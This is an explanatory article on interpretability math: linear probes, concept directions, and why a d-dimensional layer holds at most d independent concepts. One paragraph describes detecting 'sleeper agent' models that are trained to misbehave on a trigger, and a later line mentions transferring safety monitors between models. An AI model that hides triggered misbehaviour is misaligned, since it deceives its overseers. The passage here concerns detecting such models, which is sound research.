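# Linear independence of concept directions and how many concepts a d-dimensional layer can hold

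## What does it mean for a layer to hold a concept as a direction?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, often find that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. How far a list lies along that direction indicates whether the input has the property, and shifting the list along it can make the network behave as if the property were present. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks store concepts this way. However, a space of lists of d numbers has at most d linearly independent directions, and a language model seems to need far more than d concepts.

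### Activations and concepts

A layer's activation, h, is the list of d numbers it produces for one input, where d is the layer's dimension. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one activation per token at every layer, so a researcher must choose both a layer and a token. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how models represent the truth of simple statements about cities, numbers and translations. In LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with d = 5,120, they read layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, after finding that swapping activations around that point changed whether the model called a statement true or false.

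*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a concept as a function from texts to numbers. For example, the function might give 1 if the text is a question and 0 if not, or a score for how positive the text sounds. The value depends only on the text, so the concept exists whether or not any model represents it.

The result can depend on which function one picks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes to it, which are weighted sums of the activation's entries used to predict a concept. Probes for "black disc or white disc" were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my disc or your disc", tested on the same model and board, reached 99 percent at the fourth layer.

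### The geometry in two dimensions

When d = 2, an activation can be drawn as an arrow on paper. For example, (3, 1) runs from the origin to the point three steps right and one step up. The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, u·v = u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d. For (3, 1) and (1, 1) it is 4. Geometrically, the inner product is the length of the shadow u casts at a right angle onto the line through v, times the length of v, with a minus sign if the shadow falls on the opposite side of the origin from v. A linear probe reads a concept by computing this inner product, so it measures how far the activation extends along the concept's direction.

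The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. For (3, 1) and (1, 1) it is about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. The cosine is 1 when vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0 when they are orthogonal, meaning they meet at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do, and the projection of either vector onto the other is then zero.

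The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by scaling them and adding the results. One arrow spans the line it lies on, and two arrows span the plane unless they lie on the same line. Vectors are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two arrows are independent even if they are only one degree apart, but three arrows in the same plane cannot be. For example, (3, 1) is twice (1, 1) plus (1, −1). The rank of a set is the largest number of independent vectors in it. Those three arrows have rank 2, while (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−3, −3) have rank 1 because they all lie on one line.

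Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves rank, but most such changes alter angles and lengths. Independent directions therefore stay independent, while the angles between them can change. For example, suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation and halves the weight that the next layer puts on it. If that layer only takes weighted sums, the network computes what it did before. The orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are still independent but have cosine 0.6. An argument based on cosines therefore needs a reason for preferring one set of coordinates.

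### Writing a concept and reading it

"The layer represents this concept linearly" can mean two things, and much of the literature runs them together. Garg and colleagues pull them apart.

Linear representation is a claim about what the activation consists of. Each concept i has a write direction aᵢ, a fixed vector of d numbers, and the activation is the sum of the write directions, each scaled by the value zᵢ of its concept on that input:

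h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, or in short h = Az.

Here m is the number of concepts, z is the list of their values, and A is the matrix with the write directions as its columns. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every value is 0 or 1, so the activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

Linear accessibility is a claim about getting the values back out. It holds for concept i if there is a read direction bᵢ such that bᵢ·h comes within a small tolerance of zᵢ, for every input in some stated collection. Putting the first formula into the second shows what this takes:

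bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum over all other concepts j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

A good read direction has an inner product of 1 with its own write direction and keeps interference small. Interference is the part of the score that comes from other concepts.

A two-dimensional layer is enough to show that the claims are not equivalent. Let "about a cat" have write direction (1, 0) and "happy" have (1, 1). A text about a happy cat gives (2, 1). The weights (1, −1) recover the cat value and the weights (0, 1) recover the happy value, regardless of the other concept's value. A concept's read direction can therefore differ from its write direction. Add a third concept, "is a question", with write direction (0, 1). Linear representation still holds by construction, but a happy statement without a cat and a neutral question about a cat both give (1, 1), so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

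Conversely, probes can read a value that has no single write direction. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for write directions in 46 image models. They matched images showing "two" with similar images showing "three", subtracted the activations, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, the differences agreed better than chance in every combination of model and image kind. Across different kinds, they agreed better than chance in only 47 percent of comparisons. A probe for "three" can work well on digits even if the model has no common direction for "three" across digits and fingers.

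### How researchers fit a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects inputs, labels each one by whether the concept applies, runs the network on them and saves the activations from one layer. The network does not change. There are two common ways to turn the saved activations into a direction.

Logistic regression gives each activation h a score w·h + c and turns the score into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It adjusts the weights w and the constant c step by step to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The points with score zero form a flat boundary, a line if d = 2, and w is perpendicular to it. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) follows the common practice of taking the direction of w as the direction of the concept. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical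 recipe. It subtracts the mean activation, leaves out the constant so that the boundary passes through the origin, trains for 1,000 steps on 70 percent of the data with a penalty on large weights, and tests on the other 30 percent.

The difference of means is the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative examples, so it needs no training. If linear representation holds and concept i takes the values 0 and 1, the result is its write direction aᵢ plus every other write direction aⱼ multiplied by the difference between concept j's average value among the positives and among the negatives. When the other concepts are equally common in both groups, these differences are zero and the result is exactly aᵢ. Otherwise, the result also includes the write directions of the concepts whose averages differ.

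Logistic regression can find a different direction from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark imagine a dataset in which truth lies along one direction and a second concept, which varies independently of truth, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. The difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from it because this cancels some of the interference from the second concept. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together within each class, produces a similar tilt. This is a classical method called linear discriminant analysis. So the plain difference of means is closer to an estimate of a write direction, and logistic weights are closer to a read direction. Yao and colleagues treat the two as different kinds of object. If a coordinate is doubled, the write direction's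 entry there doubles too, but the probe's weight has to halve to keep its output the same.

The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two on medical questions in four models, scoring each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The gap was small in every style of text but one, where the difference of means scored higher in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

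Two directions fitted for the same concept may not point the same way, so comparing the directions of different concepts calls for caution. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the data into halves, fits a direction on each, and scores how well the two agree. For English text in the smaller of its two models, agreement at the last token was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for logistic weights. For Yoruba, both were close to zero. The comparison used one fixed penalty and did not choose layers to suit the logistic probe, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold in general.

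### What a working probe shows

If a probe succeeds on fresh data, the layer carries information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract. The probe's accuracy should be judged against a baseline. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from that of the real probe. Sometimes a fair baseline is well above chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a probe that predicts how a model will resolve conflicting instructions with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, while a classifier that saw only surface facts about the prompt, such as the type of constraint, reached 0.80.

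It can also be unclear which concept the probe has found. Among Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A probe fitted on those statements alone might be detecting probable text rather than true statements. When "not" was inserted, the correlation became −0.63, so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on statements and their negations together.

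A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the activation's component along the probe direction and checking whether the output changes. An unchanged output may only mean that the network holds a second copy of the information. A failed probe doesn't show that the concept is absent, because the concept may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

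More than one probe can work for the same concept, and this is the most awkward limitation for counting directions. Barez and colleagues describe probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on the same ranking measure as the medical probes. They explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many different directions would have separated them.

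### From word vectors to a puzzle

The idea of concepts as directions became prominent with word vectors, the lists of numbers that early language models learned for each word. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words often appears as a nearly constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". With their best vectors, this method found the right word in a large vocabulary for almost 40 percent of 8,000 grammatical analogies. The pattern did not hold consistently. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on one analogy test and under 30 percent on a larger one.

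Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied hidden layers rather than word vectors and found that linear classifiers separated the classes increasingly well with depth. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept with a handful of example images. They fitted a linear classifier to separate these from random images, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. Random sets of images also yield such a vector, so they refitted it, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, later unified offsets, probes and interventions in one formal account.

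Elhage and colleagues popularized the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers using the phrase up to that year and 612 by December 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis is that all concepts are linear directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues propose replacing it with separate claims, each about one concept in one layer of one model on one dataset.

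*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists linear independence among the stronger properties that concept directions might have, but there is reason to doubt that all of a model's concept directions could have it. Mikolov and colleagues' vocabulary had 82,000 words, and their longest vectors had 1,600 entries, so at most 1,600 of the word vectors could be independent. Garg and colleagues argue that generating text takes a vast number of concepts, apparently many more than a layer has dimensions. Barez and colleagues cite automated searches that have extracted millions of distinct directions from language models. But they still regard superposition, the storage of more concepts than dimensions in overlapping directions, as a hypothesis for such models. In the two-dimensional example, adding a third concept made a happy statement indistinguishable from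 a question about a cat. It is not obvious how a layer with a few thousand dimensions could avoid the same confusion among concepts that may number in the millions.

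## Why can a layer with d dimensions have at most d independent concept directions?

The problem with the cat, the happy text and the question arose because we put three directions into two dimensions. More generally, among any d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional layer, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The proof uses only school algebra, and it holds no matter how the network was trained, what the concepts are, or what angles their directions make.

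### Counting equations and unknowns

Vectors a₁, …, a_m are dependent if some numbers n₁, …, n_m, not all zero, satisfy

n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n_m a_m = 0.

If one of the numbers is not zero, say n₂, then dividing by it and moving the other terms across gives a₂ as a weighted sum of the other vectors. Each vector has d coordinates, so this vector equation is d ordinary equations, one per coordinate. The unknowns are the m numbers. When m = d + 1, there is one more unknown than equations.

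Such a system always has a solution other than all zeros. If all the coefficients in the first equation are zero, it always holds and we can discard it. Otherwise, we solve it for an unknown with a nonzero coefficient and substitute the result into the remaining equations, which leaves one fewer equation and one fewer unknown. We repeat this with the remaining equations. After at most d rounds, no equations are left, but at least one unknown is. We set that unknown to 1 and any others left over to 0, then work backwards to find the rest.

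Take the directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (0, 1), each of length one. The two coordinates give

n₁ + 0.6n₂ = 0 and 0.8n₂ + n₃ = 0.

So n₁ = −0.6n₂ and n₃ = −0.8n₂, where n₂ can be any number. Choosing n₂ = 1 gives n = (−0.6, 1, −0.8), which means a₂ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₃.

The textbook chapter *Section LI Linear Independence* gives an example of nine vectors with four entries each. They must be linearly dependent, whatever the entries are, because there are more vectors than entries in each vector. The limit is exactly d, not lower, because the d coordinate axes are independent.

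*The 'fundamental theorem' of (finite dimensional) vector spaces*, a lecture note, uses the same counting step to prove the slightly more general theorem that an independent set never has more members than a set that spans the space. So if r vectors span everything a layer produces, with r smaller than d, at most r independent directions fit inside that span.

### What independence buys

The first two directions, a₁ and a₂, are independent. Their cosine is 0.6, but two linear probes can still read both concepts without interference, as with "about a cat" and "happy". The read directions are b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25):

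- b₁·a₁ = 1 and b₁·a₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0
- b₂·a₁ = 0 and b₂·a₂ = 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

In matrix form this is BᵀA = I, where the columns of B are the read directions and I is the identity matrix. Since h = Az, we get Bᵀh = z. If the first concept has value 2 and the second has value 3, the activation is (3.8, 2.4), and the read directions recover 2 and 3. Reading the first concept along a₁ instead would give 3.8.

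Read directions like these exist for any independent set. We can build b₁ by subtracting from a₁ its projection onto the span of the other write directions. The remainder is at right angles to all of them, so they don't interfere with it. It can't be zero, because then a₁ would be a weighted sum of the others. We then rescale it so that its inner product with a₁ is 1. In the example, a₁ − 0.6a₂ = (0.64, −0.48), and dividing by 0.64 gives (1, −0.75).

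The rows of the pseudoinverse of A, Bᵀ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, are the read directions for all the concepts. The entries of AᵀA are the inner products between write directions, and AᵀA has an inverse exactly when those directions are independent. If they are independent and AᵀAx = 0, then the squared length of Ax is zero, so Ax = 0 and therefore x = 0. When m = d, the pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse of A. When m is smaller than d, adding to b₁ any vector at right angles to every write direction leaves all the readings unchanged. Many different probes therefore read the same concept perfectly, and the pseudoinverse gives the shortest of them.

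Conversely, if BᵀA = I and some n satisfies An = 0, then n = BᵀAn = 0, so the write directions are independent. Linear readouts can therefore recover every concept's value exactly, whatever the values are, if and only if the write directions are independent. A d-dimensional layer has at most d independent directions, so it can hold at most d concepts in this way.

This construction is older than its use in interpretability. Researchers on tensor product representations, a scheme for storing structured data in vectors, call the read directions "unbinding" vectors. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) assumes orthogonal vectors for convenience but notes that independent ones also work, with the rows of the inverse matrix as the unbinding vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* applies the idea to trained networks, including small recurrent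 networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. It approximates the activation as a sum of terms, each tying a number to its position in the list. Inverting that approximation gives a probe for the number at a given position, without the usual probe training. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones and did badly at the same positions. Similar probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence also largely matched trained probes in six language and embedding models.

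The dimension limit shows up in an earlier experiment of this kind. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) approximated the activations of a sequence-reversing network, varying the number of dimensions in the position vectors, and measured how often the network still gave the right output when the approximation replaced its own activation. Accuracy rose noticeably with each added dimension up to six, then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect, since there were six possible positions and six vectors need at least six dimensions to be independent. However, the paper calls this only the likely explanation, and the dimensions belonged to the fitted approximation, not to the network's own layer.

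However, recovering an activation exactly from its concept scores doesn't show that the concept directions are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) considers systems that convert an activation into a list of concept scores and predict from those scores alone. If the activations span an r-dimensional subspace and the system uses at least r random directions as its "concepts", the pseudoinverse almost surely recovers the whole activation from the scores. A flexible enough classifier could then predict very well from the scores even though the directions are random.

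### Beyond d, different values give the same activation

With a₃ included again, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from a text where only the second concept is present, with value 1. It could also come from a text where the first concept has value 0.6, the third has value 0.8 and the second is absent. In both cases the old probes return 0 for the first concept and 1 for the second, which is correct only for the first text.

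Better probes would not help. Whenever m is larger than d, the counting argument supplies a nonzero n with An = 0, and so

A(z + n) = Az + An = Az.

The value lists z and z + n produce the same activation. A decoder, meaning any procedure that takes an activation and returns values, therefore returns the same values for both, whether it is a weighted sum or a large neural network. In the example, the second concept's value is 1 in one text and 0 in the other, so every decoder is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of them. Adding any multiple of n to z also leaves the activation unchanged, so a whole line of value lists shares each activation. In general, the lists that share an activation form a space of at least m − d dimensions. For a million concepts in a layer with 5,120 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2-13B's layers, that space has at least 994,880 dimensions.

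Even when the write directions are linearly dependent, the first concept remains exactly readable if a₁ lies outside the span of all the others, because the construction of b₁ still works. In the two-dimensional example, every entry of n is nonzero, so all three concepts become ambiguous.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to steering, which means adding a concept's vector to an activation to change what a language model writes. With more than d concept directions, the difference between two activations doesn't determine which concepts changed or by how much. They argue that this is why the same steering vector works on one text and fails on another. In one layer of Gemma-2B-IT, they compared pairs of texts and found that similar difference vectors did not go with similar responses to steering (correlation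 −0.034). This result fits their argument, but it also fits many other explanations. They tested 100 concepts in a layer with about 2,000 dimensions, so the argument applies only if the model has many more concept directions than they tested.

Restricting the values that concepts can take sometimes removes the ambiguity, which matters only if z and z + n can both occur. If each concept in the example is either absent (0) or present (1), the difference between two lists of values has only entries of −1, 0 or 1. No multiple of (−0.6, 1, −0.8) has that form except zero, so the eight possible combinations land on eight different points, and a lookup table could decode them all. A weighted sum still could not recover the second concept, because it would have to give 1 on a₂ and 0 on both a₁ and a₃, while its value on a₂ is always 0.6 times its value on a₁ plus 0.8 times its value on a₃. The task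 is easier for a probe whose output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Restricting the values to 0 and 1 doesn't always remove the ambiguity, however. For the cat, happy and question directions, n = (1, −1, 1), so two different combinations of zeros and ones land on the same point. The most important restriction in the literature on superposition is sparsity, where only a few concepts are active on any one input.

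### The same limit on a stack of probes

So far the limit has concerned write directions, which researchers can't observe directly. What they usually have is a collection of fitted probes, and the counting argument applies to the weight vectors of those probes just as well. With d + 1 probes, one weight vector is a weighted sum of the others, for instance w₃ = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂. Taking the inner product of both sides with an activation gives

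w₃·h = c₁(w₁·h) + c₂(w₂·h).

This holds for every h, including activations from untested inputs. Suppose someone adds a third probe, with weights (0.6, 0.8), alongside b₁ and b₂. Its weights equal 0.6b₁ + b₂, so its score is always 0.6 times the first probe's score plus the second's. On the activation (3.8, 2.4), the first two scores are 2 and 3, so the third is 0.6 × 2 + 3 = 4.2.

The scores of d independent probes already determine the activation completely, so an extra probe can't add information, though it may be perfectly accurate for its own concept. With only k independent probes, where k is less than d, the activation can move in some directions without changing any score. These directions form a space of d − k dimensions. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use this to move probes from one model to another. They align only the part of each model's activations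 that affects the probe scores, and have transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for the second model.

Many probes also include a constant, so that the score is w·h + c. Lee and Kondor handle the constant in the output layer by the standard method of appending a 1 to the activation and c to the weights, which works equally well for probes. The score is then an ordinary inner product in d + 1 dimensions, so up to d + 1 scores can be independent. There are still at most d independent directions, because the weight vectors w have only d dimensions. For example, in two dimensions the scores h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂ − 1 are independent as functions, but the first two determine the third.

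Every ordinary language model contains a stack of this kind. Its output layer computes one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of the final activation. A vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens while d is a few thousand, so nearly all of these scores are fixed weighted sums of a few thousand others. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this fact to estimate d from a model's outputs. They collected outputs for many prompts and computed the singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along successive perpendicular directions. For models whose d they knew, the values dropped clearly at position d. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose d was secret, they estimated it at 4,096. Once they have collected d independent outputs, they need only d entries of any new output to calculate the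 rest, which by their estimate cuts the number of queries for one full output from at least 20,000 to 800.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives the limit as d + 1 for log-probabilities, as opposed to logits. The extra one comes from the conversion between them, not from probe constants. To turn logits into log-probabilities, the model subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, and that amount varies from one input to the next. The model can still pick a single token out of 100,000, because one logit can be the highest without the logits varying independently. But it can't produce every possible pattern of probabilities across the vocabulary, however well its earlier layers are trained.

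### Near-dependence is already expensive

Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, just as two at right angles are, but in practice they are far worse for recovering the concepts' values. Suppose the activation is h = Az + e, where e is noise. A trained network normally produces the same activation for the same input, so "noise" here means whatever Az leaves out, such as unlisted concepts. The exact probe for the first concept, b₁, then returns z₁ + b₁·e. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the error has standard deviation σ times the length of b₁.

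If two write directions a₁ and a₂ have length one and meet at an angle θ, the shortest vector b₁ that is perpendicular to a₂ and has inner product 1 with a₁ makes an angle of 90° − θ with a₁. Their inner product is the length of b₁ times sin θ. Since this equals 1, b₁ has length 1/sin θ.

In the running example the cosine is 0.6 and the sine is 0.8, so removing the overlap multiplies the noise by 1.25, the length of both (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). This increase is modest, but the factor rises to 3 at an angle of about 19 degrees (a cosine of 0.943) and to 57 at one degree.

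Using a₁ itself as the read direction avoids the extra noise but brings back the interference, so the score is z₁ + 0.6z₂ plus ordinary noise. Which probe has the smaller average squared error depends on how large z₂ tends to be. If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to z₂, the exact probe has the smaller error when the root-mean-square size of z₂ is above σ/sin θ, which here is 1.25σ. Below that, the exact probe has the larger error because it adds more noise than the interference it removes.

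A network could also compensate by writing its concepts with longer vectors, since doubling the length of a₁ halves the length of the b₁ needed to read it. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If no read or write vector is longer than γ, then as the permitted reading error shrinks to zero, the cosine between two write directions can be at most √(1 − 1/γ⁴). At γ = 1 this bound is zero, so the cosine cannot be positive.

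With more than two concepts, angles between pairs can hide the problem. The length of the shortest exact read direction is 1 divided by the distance from its write direction to the span of *all* the others (again for write directions of length one), and a vector can lie very close to that span without being close to any single member. To see this, give the running example a third dimension and lift a₃ slightly out of the plane:

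a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a₃ = (0, 0.995, 0.1).

These three directions are independent, so exact probes exist for all of them. The largest cosine between any two is about 0.8, so reading just two of the concepts exactly would multiply the noise by less than 1.7. But a₃ is only 0.1 away from the plane of a₁ and a₂, and reading all three exactly multiplies the noise by about 7.6 for a₁, 12.5 for a₂ and 10 for a₃. Halving the last coordinate of a₃ roughly doubles each factor. The factors grow without limit as that coordinate approaches zero, and at zero a₃ is back in the plane and no exact probes exist.

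## How many yes-or-no concepts can linear probes separate in d dimensions?

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept only has to put its score on the correct side of a threshold, which is easier than recovering an exact value. A d-dimensional layer can therefore sometimes hold more than d such concepts, depending on which combinations of them can occur. If every combination can occur, the limit is still d. If only a few concepts are ever true at once, a small number of dimensions is enough for any number of concepts, although some of the scores are then extremely close to the threshold.

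### When every combination can occur

A probe's boundary is the hyperplane where its score w·h + c is zero. The hyperplanes of m probes cut the space of activations into regions. All activations in one region get the same m answers, so the probes can give only as many combinations of answers as there are regions.

To count the regions, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A third line in the plane crosses the first two at two points, so it passes through three of the four existing regions and splits each of them, giving 4 + 3 = 7. In general, each new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the number of regions it splits is the number of pieces into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it. Working this through gives at most

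C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

regions, where C(m,r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. The full sum up to C(m,m) is 2^m, so all 2^m combinations fit only if m is at most d.

With m = 3 probes in d = 2 dimensions, one of the eight combinations is always missing. Take the scores h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂ − 1, with a threshold of zero. If the first two are negative, the third must be negative too, so no activation can produce "no, no, yes". For m = 20 and d = 10, the probes can reach at most 616,666 of 1,048,576 combinations, and the share falls quickly as d shrinks further. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) uses a similar formula for probes without constant terms, which reach 6 of the 8 combinations when m = 3 and d = 2. By that formula, 1,000 probes reach exactly half of all combinations in 500 dimensions, but fewer than one in a billion in 400 dimensions.

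Linear independence gives a shorter proof of the same limit. Suppose the weight vectors are dependent, so that n₁w₁ + … + n_m w_m = 0 with some nᵢ not zero. Then the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its nᵢ, is the same for every activation, because the terms that depend on the activation cancel and only the constants are left. On an input where the true concepts are exactly those with positive nᵢ, every nonzero term is positive, so the sum is positive. On an input with the opposite answers, the sum is negative. This contradicts the sum being constant, so if every combination of answers can occur, the probes' weight vectors must be linearly independent.

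A missing combination matters only if it is the correct answer for some input. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records, with 8,921 codes and d = 50. For each combination of codes in the test data, they searched for the largest ball of activations that all produce it. For one record with seven codes, they found no such ball with a radius of 10⁻⁸ or more. The classifier could not output the correct codes for that record, whatever activation the earlier layers produced.

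### Concepts with several values

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, extend the limit to concepts such as shape or color, which can take more than two values. Each value has its own linear probe, and the prediction is the value with the highest score. They prove that if these probes classify every combination correctly, d must be at least m, the number of concepts, however many values each concept has. This follows from the yes-or-no case if we keep only two values per concept, such as red and blue for color. The red score minus the blue score is a linear score that is positive for red and negative for blue. Doing the same for each concept gives m yes-or-no concepts with every combination possible, so the yes-or-no limit applies.

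A layer can represent m concepts with v values each in just m dimensions. One construction numbers each concept's values from 1 to v and sets the i-th coordinate of the activation to cᵢ, the value of concept i. It gives the probe for value j the score 2jcᵢ − j², which equals cᵢ² − (j − cᵢ)² and is therefore highest when j = cᵢ. One coordinate can thus distinguish a hundred values. In synthetic experiments, training got closest to this minimum with cross-entropy, a loss that compares the scores of a concept's values with each other. Training typically took about 2m dimensions when each value was treated as a separate yes-or-no question.

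The minimum is much higher if each probe may return only two scores, α for a match and β for a mismatch. Uselis and colleagues show that d must then be at least 1 + m(v − 1). For any input, the v scores of each concept add up to the same total, α + (v − 1)β. So once one concept's scores are known, any v − 1 scores of another concept determine its remaining score. This leaves mv − (m − 1) = 1 + m(v − 1) independent scores, except at one special ratio of α to β. With 100 concepts of ten values each, the minimum rises from 100 dimensions to 901. The previous construction needed fewer dimensions because the scores for wrong values could vary freely.

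### Probes that work on unseen combinations

Even if every combination has a region, training may not find the right boundaries, and training data rarely include every combination. Uselis and colleagues therefore ask what the activations must look like if probes trained on some combinations work on all of them. They also require stability, meaning that probes trained on different selections of combinations assign the same probabilities to every input. A selection can be either any set of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or a set of m + 1, made up of one combination and the m others that each differ from it in one concept.

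For yes-or-no concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, they prove that the activation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the shifts that turn different concepts from false to true must be orthogonal to each other. The proof relies on the fact that this training converges to the boundary as far as possible from both classes. In a selection of m + 1 combinations, only one differs from the rest in concept i, so it must lie at the minimum distance from boundary i. Every combination is the one that differs in some selection, and stability requires the boundary to be the same for every selection. All combinations on the same side of boundary i are therefore equally far from it, so changing another concept moves the activation parallel to the boundary. Changing concept i itself always moves the activation by the same amount along the probe's weight vector.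 Together, these facts imply both parts of the result. Conversely, activations with this structure meet all the requirements.

The result depends heavily on stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization. When they drop this assumption, they can construct activations in the plane that probes separate perfectly but that are not sums of per-concept vectors, and some of the regions can be arbitrarily thin. The theorem also assumes that the network is fixed and only the probes are retrained, whereas in practice the network itself learns from a single dataset.

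They tested how close real models come using CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images varied systematically in properties such as shape, size, color and position. For each value of each property, they averaged the activations of all images that had it, then tried to rebuild each image's activation as a sum of these averages. They used only the part of the activation that the probes use, and rescaled it to keep a few large directions from dominating. The sums explained about 40 to 60 percent of the variation (R² of 0.4 to 0.6), compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The average cosine between shifts for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

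The theorem's ideal is an R² of 1 and a cosine of 0, so these models have some of the predicted structure but fall well short of the ideal. When probes were trained on 10 percent of all combinations, models with a higher R² also did better on unseen combinations. This correlation fits the theory, but better training could improve R² and performance on unseen combinations separately. The tests also don't show what happens near the limit, because they involve few concepts, with only six varying in one of the datasets, dSprites.

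### When few concepts are true at once

Many combinations of concepts never occur in practice. For example, a short text is rarely in French, German and Japanese at once. If at most one of m concepts can be true on any input, two dimensions are enough for any m. The activation can be at angle 2πi/m on a circle of radius one when concept i is true, and at the center when none is. Probe i uses the point for concept i as its weights. Its score is 1 when concept i is true, cos(2π/m) when either neighboring concept is true, and lower for concepts farther around the circle. A threshold just below 1 therefore separates "true" from "false".

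With many concepts, the threshold has to fit into a very small gap. For m concepts, the gap is 1 − cos(2π/m), which is about 2π²/m² when m is large. That is about 0.002 for 100 concepts and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a million.

If up to s concepts can be true at once, 2s + 1 dimensions are enough. Number the concepts from 1 to m, call the set of true ones S, and choose some ε between 0 and 1. The aim is to give concept i the score

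ε − the product of (i − j)² over all j in S.

If concept i is true, one of the factors is zero and the score is ε. If it is false, every factor is the square of a nonzero whole number, so the product is at least 1 and the score is negative. (If no concept is true, the product counts as 1.) Multiplying out the brackets gives a polynomial in i of degree at most 2s, which has 2s + 1 coefficients. Let the activation be the list of these coefficients, which depend only on which concepts are true, and give probe i the fixed weights (1, i, i², …, i^(2s)). Their inner product is the score.

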